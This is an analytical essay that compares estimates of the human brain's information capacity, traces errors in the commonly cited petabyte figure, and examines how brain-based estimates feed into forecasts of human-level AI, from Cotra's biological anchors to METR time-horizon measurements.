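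*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* depends on a similar total. Its author, Andrew Knight, allows 200,000 bits for everything a person can sense at one moment, and 15 moments per second for 100 years. This comes to 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits, 3.4 times his estimate of the brain's capacity. He argues that the brain would have to hold all this information because each conscious experience depends on every earlier one.

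But something can depend on its whole history without storing that history. The balance of a savings account that earns interest depends on the size and timing of every past deposit, yet the bank can record it as a single number. The brain could likewise change with each experience while keeping only a small part of what it sensed.

A blog post, *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* (2014), also arrives at 10²⁰ bits. It lists 10¹³ synapses and 10²⁶ molecules, assumes the brain's capacity lies between the two, and takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Ma and Guo's higher estimate, 6 × 10¹⁹ bits, is close to this. The agreement is a coincidence, because one figure is a sum of impulses, another is an average of synapse and molecule counts, and the third is a count of possible patterns of activity.

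### Checking the petabyte

Many articles give the brain's capacity as a petabyte. The figure appears in the Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), the press release for the rat study that found 26 spine sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. In it, Terrence Sejnowski says the new measurements raise conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte".

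The release doesn't give the number of synapses behind this figure, but the multiplication is easy to check:

| Synapses | Capacity at 4.7 bits each |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 59 terabytes |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ (central estimate) | 118 terabytes |
| 10¹⁵ (top of the usual range) | 588 terabytes |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1 petabyte |

Storing a petabyte therefore requires more than eight times the central estimate of the number of synapses. Even 10¹⁵ synapses, the upper limit in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, would not be enough.

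One possible explanation is that someone confused bits with bytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10¹⁵ bits would take 2.1 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is very close to the central estimate.

Another possibility is that someone multiplied an older estimate by ten. AI Impacts quotes a common calculation in which 100 billion neurons have 1,000 connections each and each connection stores one byte. The total is 100 terabytes, and ten times that is a petabyte. But the older estimate already uses 8 bits per synapse, and replacing them with the rat study's 4.7 bits lowers the total to 59 terabytes.

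The factor of ten makes more sense as a comparison of the number of synapse sizes. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, researchers had previously identified only small, medium and large synapses. Going from three sizes to 26 is nearly a ninefold increase, but the information per synapse rises only from 1.6 to 4.7 bits, or about threefold.

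### How figures change when authors cite them

The researchers made a more cautious claim than the petabyte figure. In a passage that R&D World quotes, they wrote that the brain's total capacity "may have been underestimated by an order of magnitude". Tom Bartol, the study's lead author, told Scientific American that a precise measurement for the whole brain was still "a long way off".

Later papers nevertheless credit the study with whole-brain totals, and the totals differ. Ma and Guo cite it for 500 terabytes to 1 petabyte (4 to 8 × 10¹⁵ bits). *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* cites it for an upper bound of 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

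*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts a capacity of 10¹⁵ bytes (1,000 terabytes), which is more than its own inputs support. It mistakes 4.7 bits per synapse for 4.7 states. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the most it allows, 4.7 states per synapse would give 279 terabytes. Correcting the error would raise this to 588 terabytes, still well short of the adopted capacity.

Copying errors can also change an estimate. *The OAR Model of Neural Informatics* (Wang, 2007) repeats the claim about 10⁸⁴³² bits, but an online listing of the article loses the exponent and gives the figure as "108,432 bits", which is less than 14 kilobytes.

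Sometimes an author keeps a popular figure despite calculating a different one. AI Impacts gives a best guess of 10 to 100 terabytes, less than the 180 to 320 terabytes it calculates from its own synapse count. It defers to the journalist Forrest Wickman, who says most computational neuroscientists give the lower range. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear from his article whether these experts disagree about the number of synapses or about how synapses store information.

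The highest guess in Wickman's article is 2.5 petabytes. With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, it would require 100 bits per synapse.

### The published figures in one unit

| Source | Published figure | In bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10⁹ bits | 10⁹ | What an adult has learned and retained |
| AI Impacts, best guess | 10 to 100 terabytes | 0.8 to 8 × 10¹⁴ | Synapses, at about one byte each |
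| *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | Distinguishable states of synapses, using too many synapses |
| Salk Institute | At least 1 petabyte | 8 × 10¹⁵ | Distinguishable states of synapses, with no synapse count |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁵ bytes | 8 × 10¹⁵ | Distinguishable states of synapses, roughly rounded |
| AI Impacts, highest guess it quotes | 2.5 petabytes | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Unclear |
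| Ma and Guo, conservative | 8.24 petabytes | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | Possible patterns of activity |
| Ma and Guo, aggressive | 7.48 exabytes | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | Possible patterns of activity in nested groups |
| *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* | 10²⁰ bits | 10²⁰ | A midpoint between synapses and molecules |
| Von Neumann | About 10²⁰ bits | 10²⁰ | All neural impulses in a lifetime |
| Wang and colleagues | 10⁸⁴³² bits | 10⁸⁴³² | Ways to connect one neuron |

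Only the best guess from AI Impacts and the figures in the next three rows are estimates of how much information the states of the brain's synapses could hold. Those four estimates differ by a factor of up to 100, and much of that difference comes from the one-petabyte estimate, which is unsupported.

### Measurement error and disagreement over definitions

Better data can reduce measurement error. In the neocortical synapse count by Tang's team, for example, about two-thirds of the variance came from examining only a few blocks of tissue per brain. Four times as many blocks would cut this part of the variance to a quarter and lower the standard deviation from 17% of the mean to about 12%. Most of the remaining variance would reflect real differences between people.

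The brain's physical capacity (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits) and an adult's stored information (about 10¹⁰ bits) are different quantities, so measuring more tissue would not bring them closer together. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 3.3 × 10¹² bits, which is neither what a brain can hold nor what a person has learned. An ordinary average gives 5.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is half the physical capacity. It is better to report the two estimates separately.

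Landauer asked whether human memory amounts to millions, billions, or millions of billions of bits. A person has learned billions of bits, but a brain could hold about a million billion.

Westbury (2015), in *On Counting Wisps*, raises a more basic objection. He finds it implausible that the brain stores memories as separate items, and asks, "What exactly are we to count?" This is a good objection to counting memories, but a weaker one to estimates of physical capacity, which are based on counting the states of synapses and don't require each memory to have its own place.

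The memory researcher Paul Reber gives another reason to distinguish capacity from stored information. He told Scientific American that running out of space isn't why people forget. He compared the brain to an iPod with unlimited capacity, whose owner would still have to buy and upload every song. Reber also considers it almost impossible to measure everything a brain has stored, because that includes how to speak, move and express emotions. This suggests that the estimate of stored information needs wide error margins, but it doesn't make the physical capacity any less certain.

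Estimates of different quantities can look like progress when they are treated as estimates of the same one. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes a trend from von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits, through estimates based on synapse counts, to Landauer's better supported 10⁹. Landauer's figure may well be the best supported, but it measures a different quantity, so it doesn't correct the others.

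An error bar can also hide differences in definition. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* reports that estimates of the brain's processing speed range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending on which events in the brain count as operations. It uses a central value of 10¹⁶, with an uncertainty of at least one order of magnitude either way. But an author who counts only spikes crossing synapses and one who also counts processing in the dendrites could agree on every measurement and still give different totals. A separate estimate for each definition would show how much of the range comes from the definitions.

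### Combining the errors

Once the definition is fixed, the remaining errors can be combined. Multiplying the factors in an estimate is the same as adding their logarithms. For physical capacity, the central values are 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 3 bits per synapse, and multipliers of 1.5 for plasticity and 1.2 for dendritic branches. Their base-10 logarithms add up to

14.30 + 0.48 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 15.03 (after rounding),

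and 10^15.03 is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits.

We can also express the uncertainty in each factor in orders of magnitude. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard deviation of 0.25 means the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 10^0.25, or 1.8, of the estimate. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations.

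Here is an illustration with five assumed uncertainties. The first four roughly match the ranges for known mechanisms, and the last is a guess about stores that nobody has measured.

| Factor | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | As a factor either way | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 0.25 | 1.8 | 5% |
| Bits per synapse | 0.15 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Fraction a network can recall | 0.5 | 3.2 | 18% |
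| Plasticity and dendritic branches | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Unmeasured stores | 1.0 | 10 | 73% |

The combined standard deviation is

√(0.25² + 0.15² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 1.0²) = √1.375 ≈ 1.17,

which is a factor of 15 either way. A 95% range would extend about 200-fold in each direction. Simply adding the five standard deviations would give 2.1 orders of magnitude, but that would be right only if all the errors pointed in the same direction.

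Most of the total uncertainty comes from the last factor. Knowing the synapse count exactly would lower the total only from 1.17 to 1.15, and knowing all of the first four factors exactly would still leave it at 1.0. Halving the uncertainty in the last factor would lower the total to 0.79.

The definition of capacity determines which rows belong in the calculation. Physical capacity doesn't depend on what a network can recall, so it excludes the row for recall. If the definition also excludes unmeasured stores, only the uncertainties in the number of synapses, bits per synapse, and plasticity and branches remain. They combine to 0.35 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.3, which gives a range of about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits.

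### When the errors aren't independent

Some errors reinforce each other. If the software for finding synapses misses the smallest ones, the synapse count will be too low, and the range of sizes will look too narrow, so the estimate of bits per synapse may be too low as well. If those two errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.15 would add to 0.40, instead of the 0.29 they give when independent.

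Other errors partly cancel. Finer differences in synaptic strength add little to what a network can recall, so someone who overestimates bits per synapse will also underestimate the usable fraction.

The simplest solution is to estimate recallable bits per synapse as a single factor. If that factor has a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncertainty in retrievable capacity is √(0.25² + 0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.59, again leaving out unmeasured stores. That is a factor of about four above or below the central estimate of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits.

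Double counting is harder to notice because it shifts the estimate without widening the error bar. The upper ends of the ranges for plasticity and for dendritic branches both include the information in a synapse's exact position, so multiplying them would count that information twice. A synapse holds 8.2 bits, with 3 for weight, 3.2 for wiring and 2 for hidden states, and the extra 38% for branches would wrongly add 3.1 bits.

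### Unknown mechanisms

A symmetric error bar is a poor way to represent stores that nobody has found. A standard deviation of 1.0 in log10 units implies that a tenfold decrease is as likely as a tenfold increase, but discovering a new store can't lower the estimate of the brain's physical capacity.

Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that no important store is missing and a 10% chance that molecules inside neurons multiply the capacity by 100. The average capacity is then 10.9 times the present estimate, averaging the logarithms gives 1.6 times the estimate, and the median is the estimate itself. Only the median is a possible capacity under these assumptions, because the true value is either the present estimate or 100 times it.

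An estimate is clearer if it gives both possibilities, 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits without molecular storage and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ with it, and the probability of each. An experiment that ruled out molecular storage would eliminate the higher figure, while a better synapse count would change both figures but not show which is right.

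## What the estimates imply for human-level AI timelines

Forecasters turn an estimate about the brain into a date for human-level AI in three steps. They decide how large an artificial network must be to match a person, work out how much computation it would take to train, and estimate when a developer could afford that computation. Memory capacity matters only for the first step, and the best-known forecast of this kind derived the network's size from the brain's processing speed instead.

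### Carlsmith's estimate of processing speed

In 2020, Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. He gave most weight to a count of the signals between neurons. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, they receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the range would be 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

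Another method takes a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's shorter summary, does this for the retina. Hans Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A third method uses the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy for erasing a bit to set an upper limit.

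Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and he gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He points out that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is required.

When he published, a $10,000 graphics chip could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a $1 billion supercomputer could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. If his best guess is right, hardware fast enough to run a human-level system already existed. Training such a system takes much more computation than running it. An image classifier he cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

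### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her "anchors" are quantities from biology that might indicate this amount.

She assumed that the trained system would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Neural networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expected that 0.1 to 10 runs a second would match a person's speed. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a system running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴.

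Dividing the brain's physical capacity by 3.6 bits per parameter gives almost the same number of parameters as her calculation. The match is a coincidence, because her calculation doesn't include how many bits a synapse or a parameter holds.

Her formula for the training computation is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it needs, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, while a model that learns to manage a long project might have to wait months.

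A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 follow-up, quotes a median of 22 trillion data points from the original report. With a horizon of 30 seconds, training would take 10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³ = 6.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and with a horizon of one year, 7 × 10³⁶, about a million times as much. Giving the model ten times as many parameters and running it ten times as fast would raise the total only 63-fold. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

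| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴, which Cotra raised about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, with short, medium or long horizons | The brain's speed and the data needs of existing networks | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Genome | The same, but with one parameter for each byte in the genome | 3 × 10³³ |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

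For the evolution anchor, she assumed 10²¹ worm-like animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, over 10¹⁶ seconds. She gave a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that the anchor may not be an upper limit, because repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' surroundings.

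She was sceptical of the lifetime anchor because, if so little computation were enough, several companies could already have afforded to build a transformative system, and none had. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷.

### From 2053 to 2030

To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra combined these estimates into a weighted average and projected how quickly spending would grow, chip prices would fall and training methods would improve. The median date was in the early 2050s. Two years later, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

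She changed her forecast without any new measurement of the brain. One reason was that she had decided AI able to do most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up progress towards everything else. She also thought developers might train such a system with short horizons, and AI had improved faster than she expected.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of the error in Cotra's original forecast to one input, the growth of effective compute. This measure combines growth in computation with improvements in training methods. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to figures from the research institute Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with computation growing 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. She had assumed that efficiency would improve by only about 30% a year.

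That assumption came mainly from a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she suspected that progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress on harder problems. Later research found instead that efficiency improved faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

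In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion. But that agreement doesn't show that 2030 is right, and in February 2026 he still thought nobody had built AGI.

The anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, though that may have been luck. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach. A weighted average of rival theories can be close to the right answer even if most of the theories are wrong.

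### How far a change in size moves the date

A simpler calculation shows how much the brain estimate matters. Training a standard network takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

Training a neural network takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to correct the network. Under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling rule, training uses computation most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would then need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

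Suppose the largest training run in September 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest run grows fivefold a year. The required run needs 2,400 times as much computation, so it would become possible after log(2,400) / log(5) = 4.8 years, in mid-2030. A network with ten times as many parameters would also need ten times as many tokens, so training it would take 100 times as much computation and become possible 2.9 years later.

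The table repeats the calculation for several sizes, and for the slower growth of 3.6-fold a year.

| Parameters | What the size represents | Training FLOP | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10¹¹ | Upper limit on what an adult has stored | 9 × 10²⁴ | Already possible | Already possible |
| 3.1 × 10¹³ | Retrievable capacity | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.4 | 4.2 |
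| 10¹⁴ | A round number for comparison | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | Physical capacity | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 10¹⁵ | One parameter per synapse, at the highest usual count | 1.2 × 10³² | 7.7 | 9.7 |

Even large errors in the brain estimate change the date by only a few years. At fivefold growth, the fourfold uncertainty in retrievable capacity shifts the date by 1.7 years in either direction. The definition of capacity matters more, since a network big enough to hold what a person has stored is already affordable, while one that matches the brain's physical capacity is six years away.

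The dates are much more sensitive to a slowdown in growth. If computation only doubled each year, the 2,400-fold gap would take 11 years to close instead of five. Cotra expects such a slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s if transformative AI hasn't arrived, because companies would by then be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that spending quickly.

### Data, feedback and better methods

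There may not be enough text to train a network of the size assumed above. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 600 times the 3.2 trillion estimated in 2022 to be publicly available. That estimate was probably too low, because developers have since trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, but even that is less than 1% of what the network would need.

Developers could add audio and video to the training data, or train a larger network on less data than the rule recommends. Training 10¹⁴ parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be possible in under two years if training compute grows fivefold a year. Using less data would reduce the compute needed to train a brain-sized network, but there would be less reason to expect the network to perform like a brain.

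The 2022 rule also led to an argument in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Cotra's original report had assumed that larger networks need somewhat less data per parameter. Learning that they need more pushes the forecast date back if human-level AI must have a fixed, brain-like number of parameters. But if it only has to reach a fixed level of performance, the same discovery brings the date forward, because it shows how to reach that level with less computation. One commenter thought it perverse to lengthen a forecast because researchers had found a more efficient way to train, and the objection is sound unless human-level AI does require a brain-like number of parameters.

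The brain may have so many synapses partly to make up for limited experience. Applying the rule to 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses gives 4 × 10¹⁵ data points, which a person would need about 42 million years to take in at three a second. An artificial network can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, so it might reach the same ability with fewer parameters. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the difference, partly because the cortex may learn so differently from language models that the rule doesn't apply to it.

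Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, doesn't fit the rule well either. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every token. But if it writes 100,000 tokens of code and is graded only on whether the program works, it gets at most one bit of feedback for the whole attempt. Cotra accounts for this problem with her horizon length, and notes that developers might reduce it by splitting a long task into parts or having people rate intermediate steps.

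Faster algorithmic progress shortens the timeline if the goal is a fixed level of performance. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold per year, the 2,400-fold gap closes in 3.3 years. But algorithmic progress doesn't reduce the 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP needed to train a network with 10¹⁴ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. If better methods let a smaller network do the same job, then human-level performance doesn't require a network the size of the brain.

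Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and computation in a different way. If a network with 10¹⁴ parameters used only 1% of them for each token, training it on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year, that would be possible after two years, compared with nearly five years for a network that used all its parameters.

### Whether AI needs a brain-sized network

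The human brain's capacity is enough for human intelligence, given the way the brain learns. A neural network might need less capacity, or it might need more if it learns less efficiently. Byrnes gives the example of chess, which a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has roughly a billion synapses.

Some forecasters use brain size as a rough guide anyway, since the brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's method on this basis, though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of it. On this view, a brain-based date is roughly when too little computation would no longer be a good explanation for why human-level AI doesn't exist.

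Jacob Cannell's model predicts the capability of both brains and artificial networks from the total computation in their training, and he doesn't treat the number of parameters as the main requirement. He compared animal brains, parts of brains and well-known AI systems, and found that the more capable ones generally had more training computation. He estimates that the human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations by adulthood, and in 2022 he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

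The comparison is suggestive, but Cannell ranked the systems himself, and some rankings are hard to defend. He placed a program that learned to play Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven, although it could do nothing else. His threshold is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor without her upward adjustment. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 50 times that much computation, so if he is right, computation is no longer the main obstacle. He accepts that AGI may also need new algorithms, and his model can't predict when those would be found.

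Byrnes goes further and gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer from 2023 could run human-level AI at human speed. Besides his argument about memory, he estimates that the brain's synapses handle 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second and allows 1 FLOP per spike. The computer's graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He thinks the real requirement could be perhaps 100 times lower, because a program could use the brain's methods without simulating its cells.

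His claim applies a few years after someone has worked out how to build such a system, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. It does suggest that training could take little compute. Running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the 20 years it takes a person to grow up would use 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than GPT-3's training used. One of his reasons for doubt is that AI researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with far more computation. Current models seem to learn this way, since they need vastly more text than a person does.

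Forecasters disagreed widely about how much computing power human-level AI would need. Byrnes notes that the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, thousands of times his own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who warns of extinction risk, rejects this approach. As Astral Codex Ten describes his argument, the computation needed for AI depends on what people know how to build, so a quantity from biology can't determine when it will arrive. People couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920, and a calculation based on birds wouldn't have predicted when they would learn how. He expected a new approach to AI to make the projections irrelevant. He also thought timelines were probably shorter than Cotra's, since either current methods would succeed early or researchers would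 have decades to find better ones.

Alexander replies that no such shift had happened by early 2026 and that growth in computation had predicted progress well. But that success supports projecting from the performance of AI systems more than basing the projection on a brain. Yudkowsky's argument that timelines could be short for more than one reason has also held up better than Cotra's original date.

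His more extreme claims have less support. He has said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably manage it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes replies that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. That is about 1% of the 10¹⁰ bits an adult has stored.

### If the omitted biology matters

Other critics think brain-based forecasts are far too optimistic because they leave out most of what happens inside neurons. If each of the 10 million parameters in Beniaguev's neuron model takes two operations every millisecond, imitating all 86 billion neurons would take 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than a million times Carlsmith's best guess. But the later model with 8,000 parameters lowers the total to about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

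Theories that place consciousness in quantum effects inside neurons imply much higher estimates of the brain's computing power. Elhefnawy (2022) mentions an estimate by Jack Tuszynski and colleagues that is about a trillion times the usual figure of tens of quadrillions of operations per second. He notes that no empirical evidence supports such theories.

As long as training computation keeps growing quickly, even a large increase in the estimate of the brain's capacity delays human-level AI by a modest number of years. If molecular storage raised that capacity 100-fold and AI had to match it, training would take 10,000 times as much computation, which would add 5.7 years if computation grew fivefold a year. A trillionfold increase in training computation would add 17 years at that rate, but developers could hardly sustain it for that long. Much longer timelines therefore depend on slower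 growth as well as a more complex brain.

They also depend on AI having to reproduce the omitted biology to match human abilities. Byrnes compares this to running old console games on a modern computer. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to emulate a Super Nintendo perfectly, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Simulating every process in a neuron may likewise require far more computation than reproducing what the neuron contributes to thought.

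### What smaller models can already do

GPT-5.5 has an estimated 4.7 trillion parameters, about 2% of the estimated number of synapses in the brain. Yet models of roughly this size can write working software, and they store more obscure facts than any one person knows.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026, Alexander wrote that the time horizon was approaching a day. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need as many parameters as a brain has synapses to do hours of skilled work. It is weaker evidence about work that takes months, or about reliability, since a model still fails half the tasks at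 its time horizon.

The number of parameters still limits how much a model knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work when the scientist had 10 to 50 citations. Reasoning, however, needs fewer parameters as methods improve. The paper cites a trend of ability per parameter doubling every three and a half months, but its own example implies slower progress. If a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, the doubling time is about 11 months. Even at that pace, an estimate of the parameters needed for human-level reasoning would be ten times too high within three years.

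Models also learn much less efficiently than people. If human-level AI must learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, spare capacity like the brain's might still matter.

### What current forecasts use instead

Newer forecasts mostly start from what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model calculates how much effective compute this would take, as Cotra's did, but bases the calculation on METR's time horizons instead of the brain.

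If the time horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours after 3.4 doublings, or a little over a year. Alexander reports the group's guess that AI could begin seriously speeding up its own development once its horizon reaches a few weeks to a few months. Doubling the estimated number of synapses in the brain would not change this calculation.

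METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and success on a well-defined test may not carry over to ordinary work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) therefore has the advantage of also using how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. It reports slightly shorter timelines than before and somewhat more confidence in them.

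Revenue and research speed measure real effects more directly than benchmarks do, but forecasters still have to judge how they relate to human-level AI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* illustrates the difficulty with a forecast its author once wrote, in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than 1,000-fold apart. The author therefore presented a flowchart of possible pathways instead of relying on one number.

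Personal judgement can be uneven even when the forecaster knows the subject well. One commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 probabilities implied a 3.75% chance of transformative AI in each year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1% a year for the following decade. Cotra defended the general shape by arguing that rapid growth in spending would eventually end. The commenter agreed but said such a sharp drop made sense only if she was very sure the growth would end around 2040.
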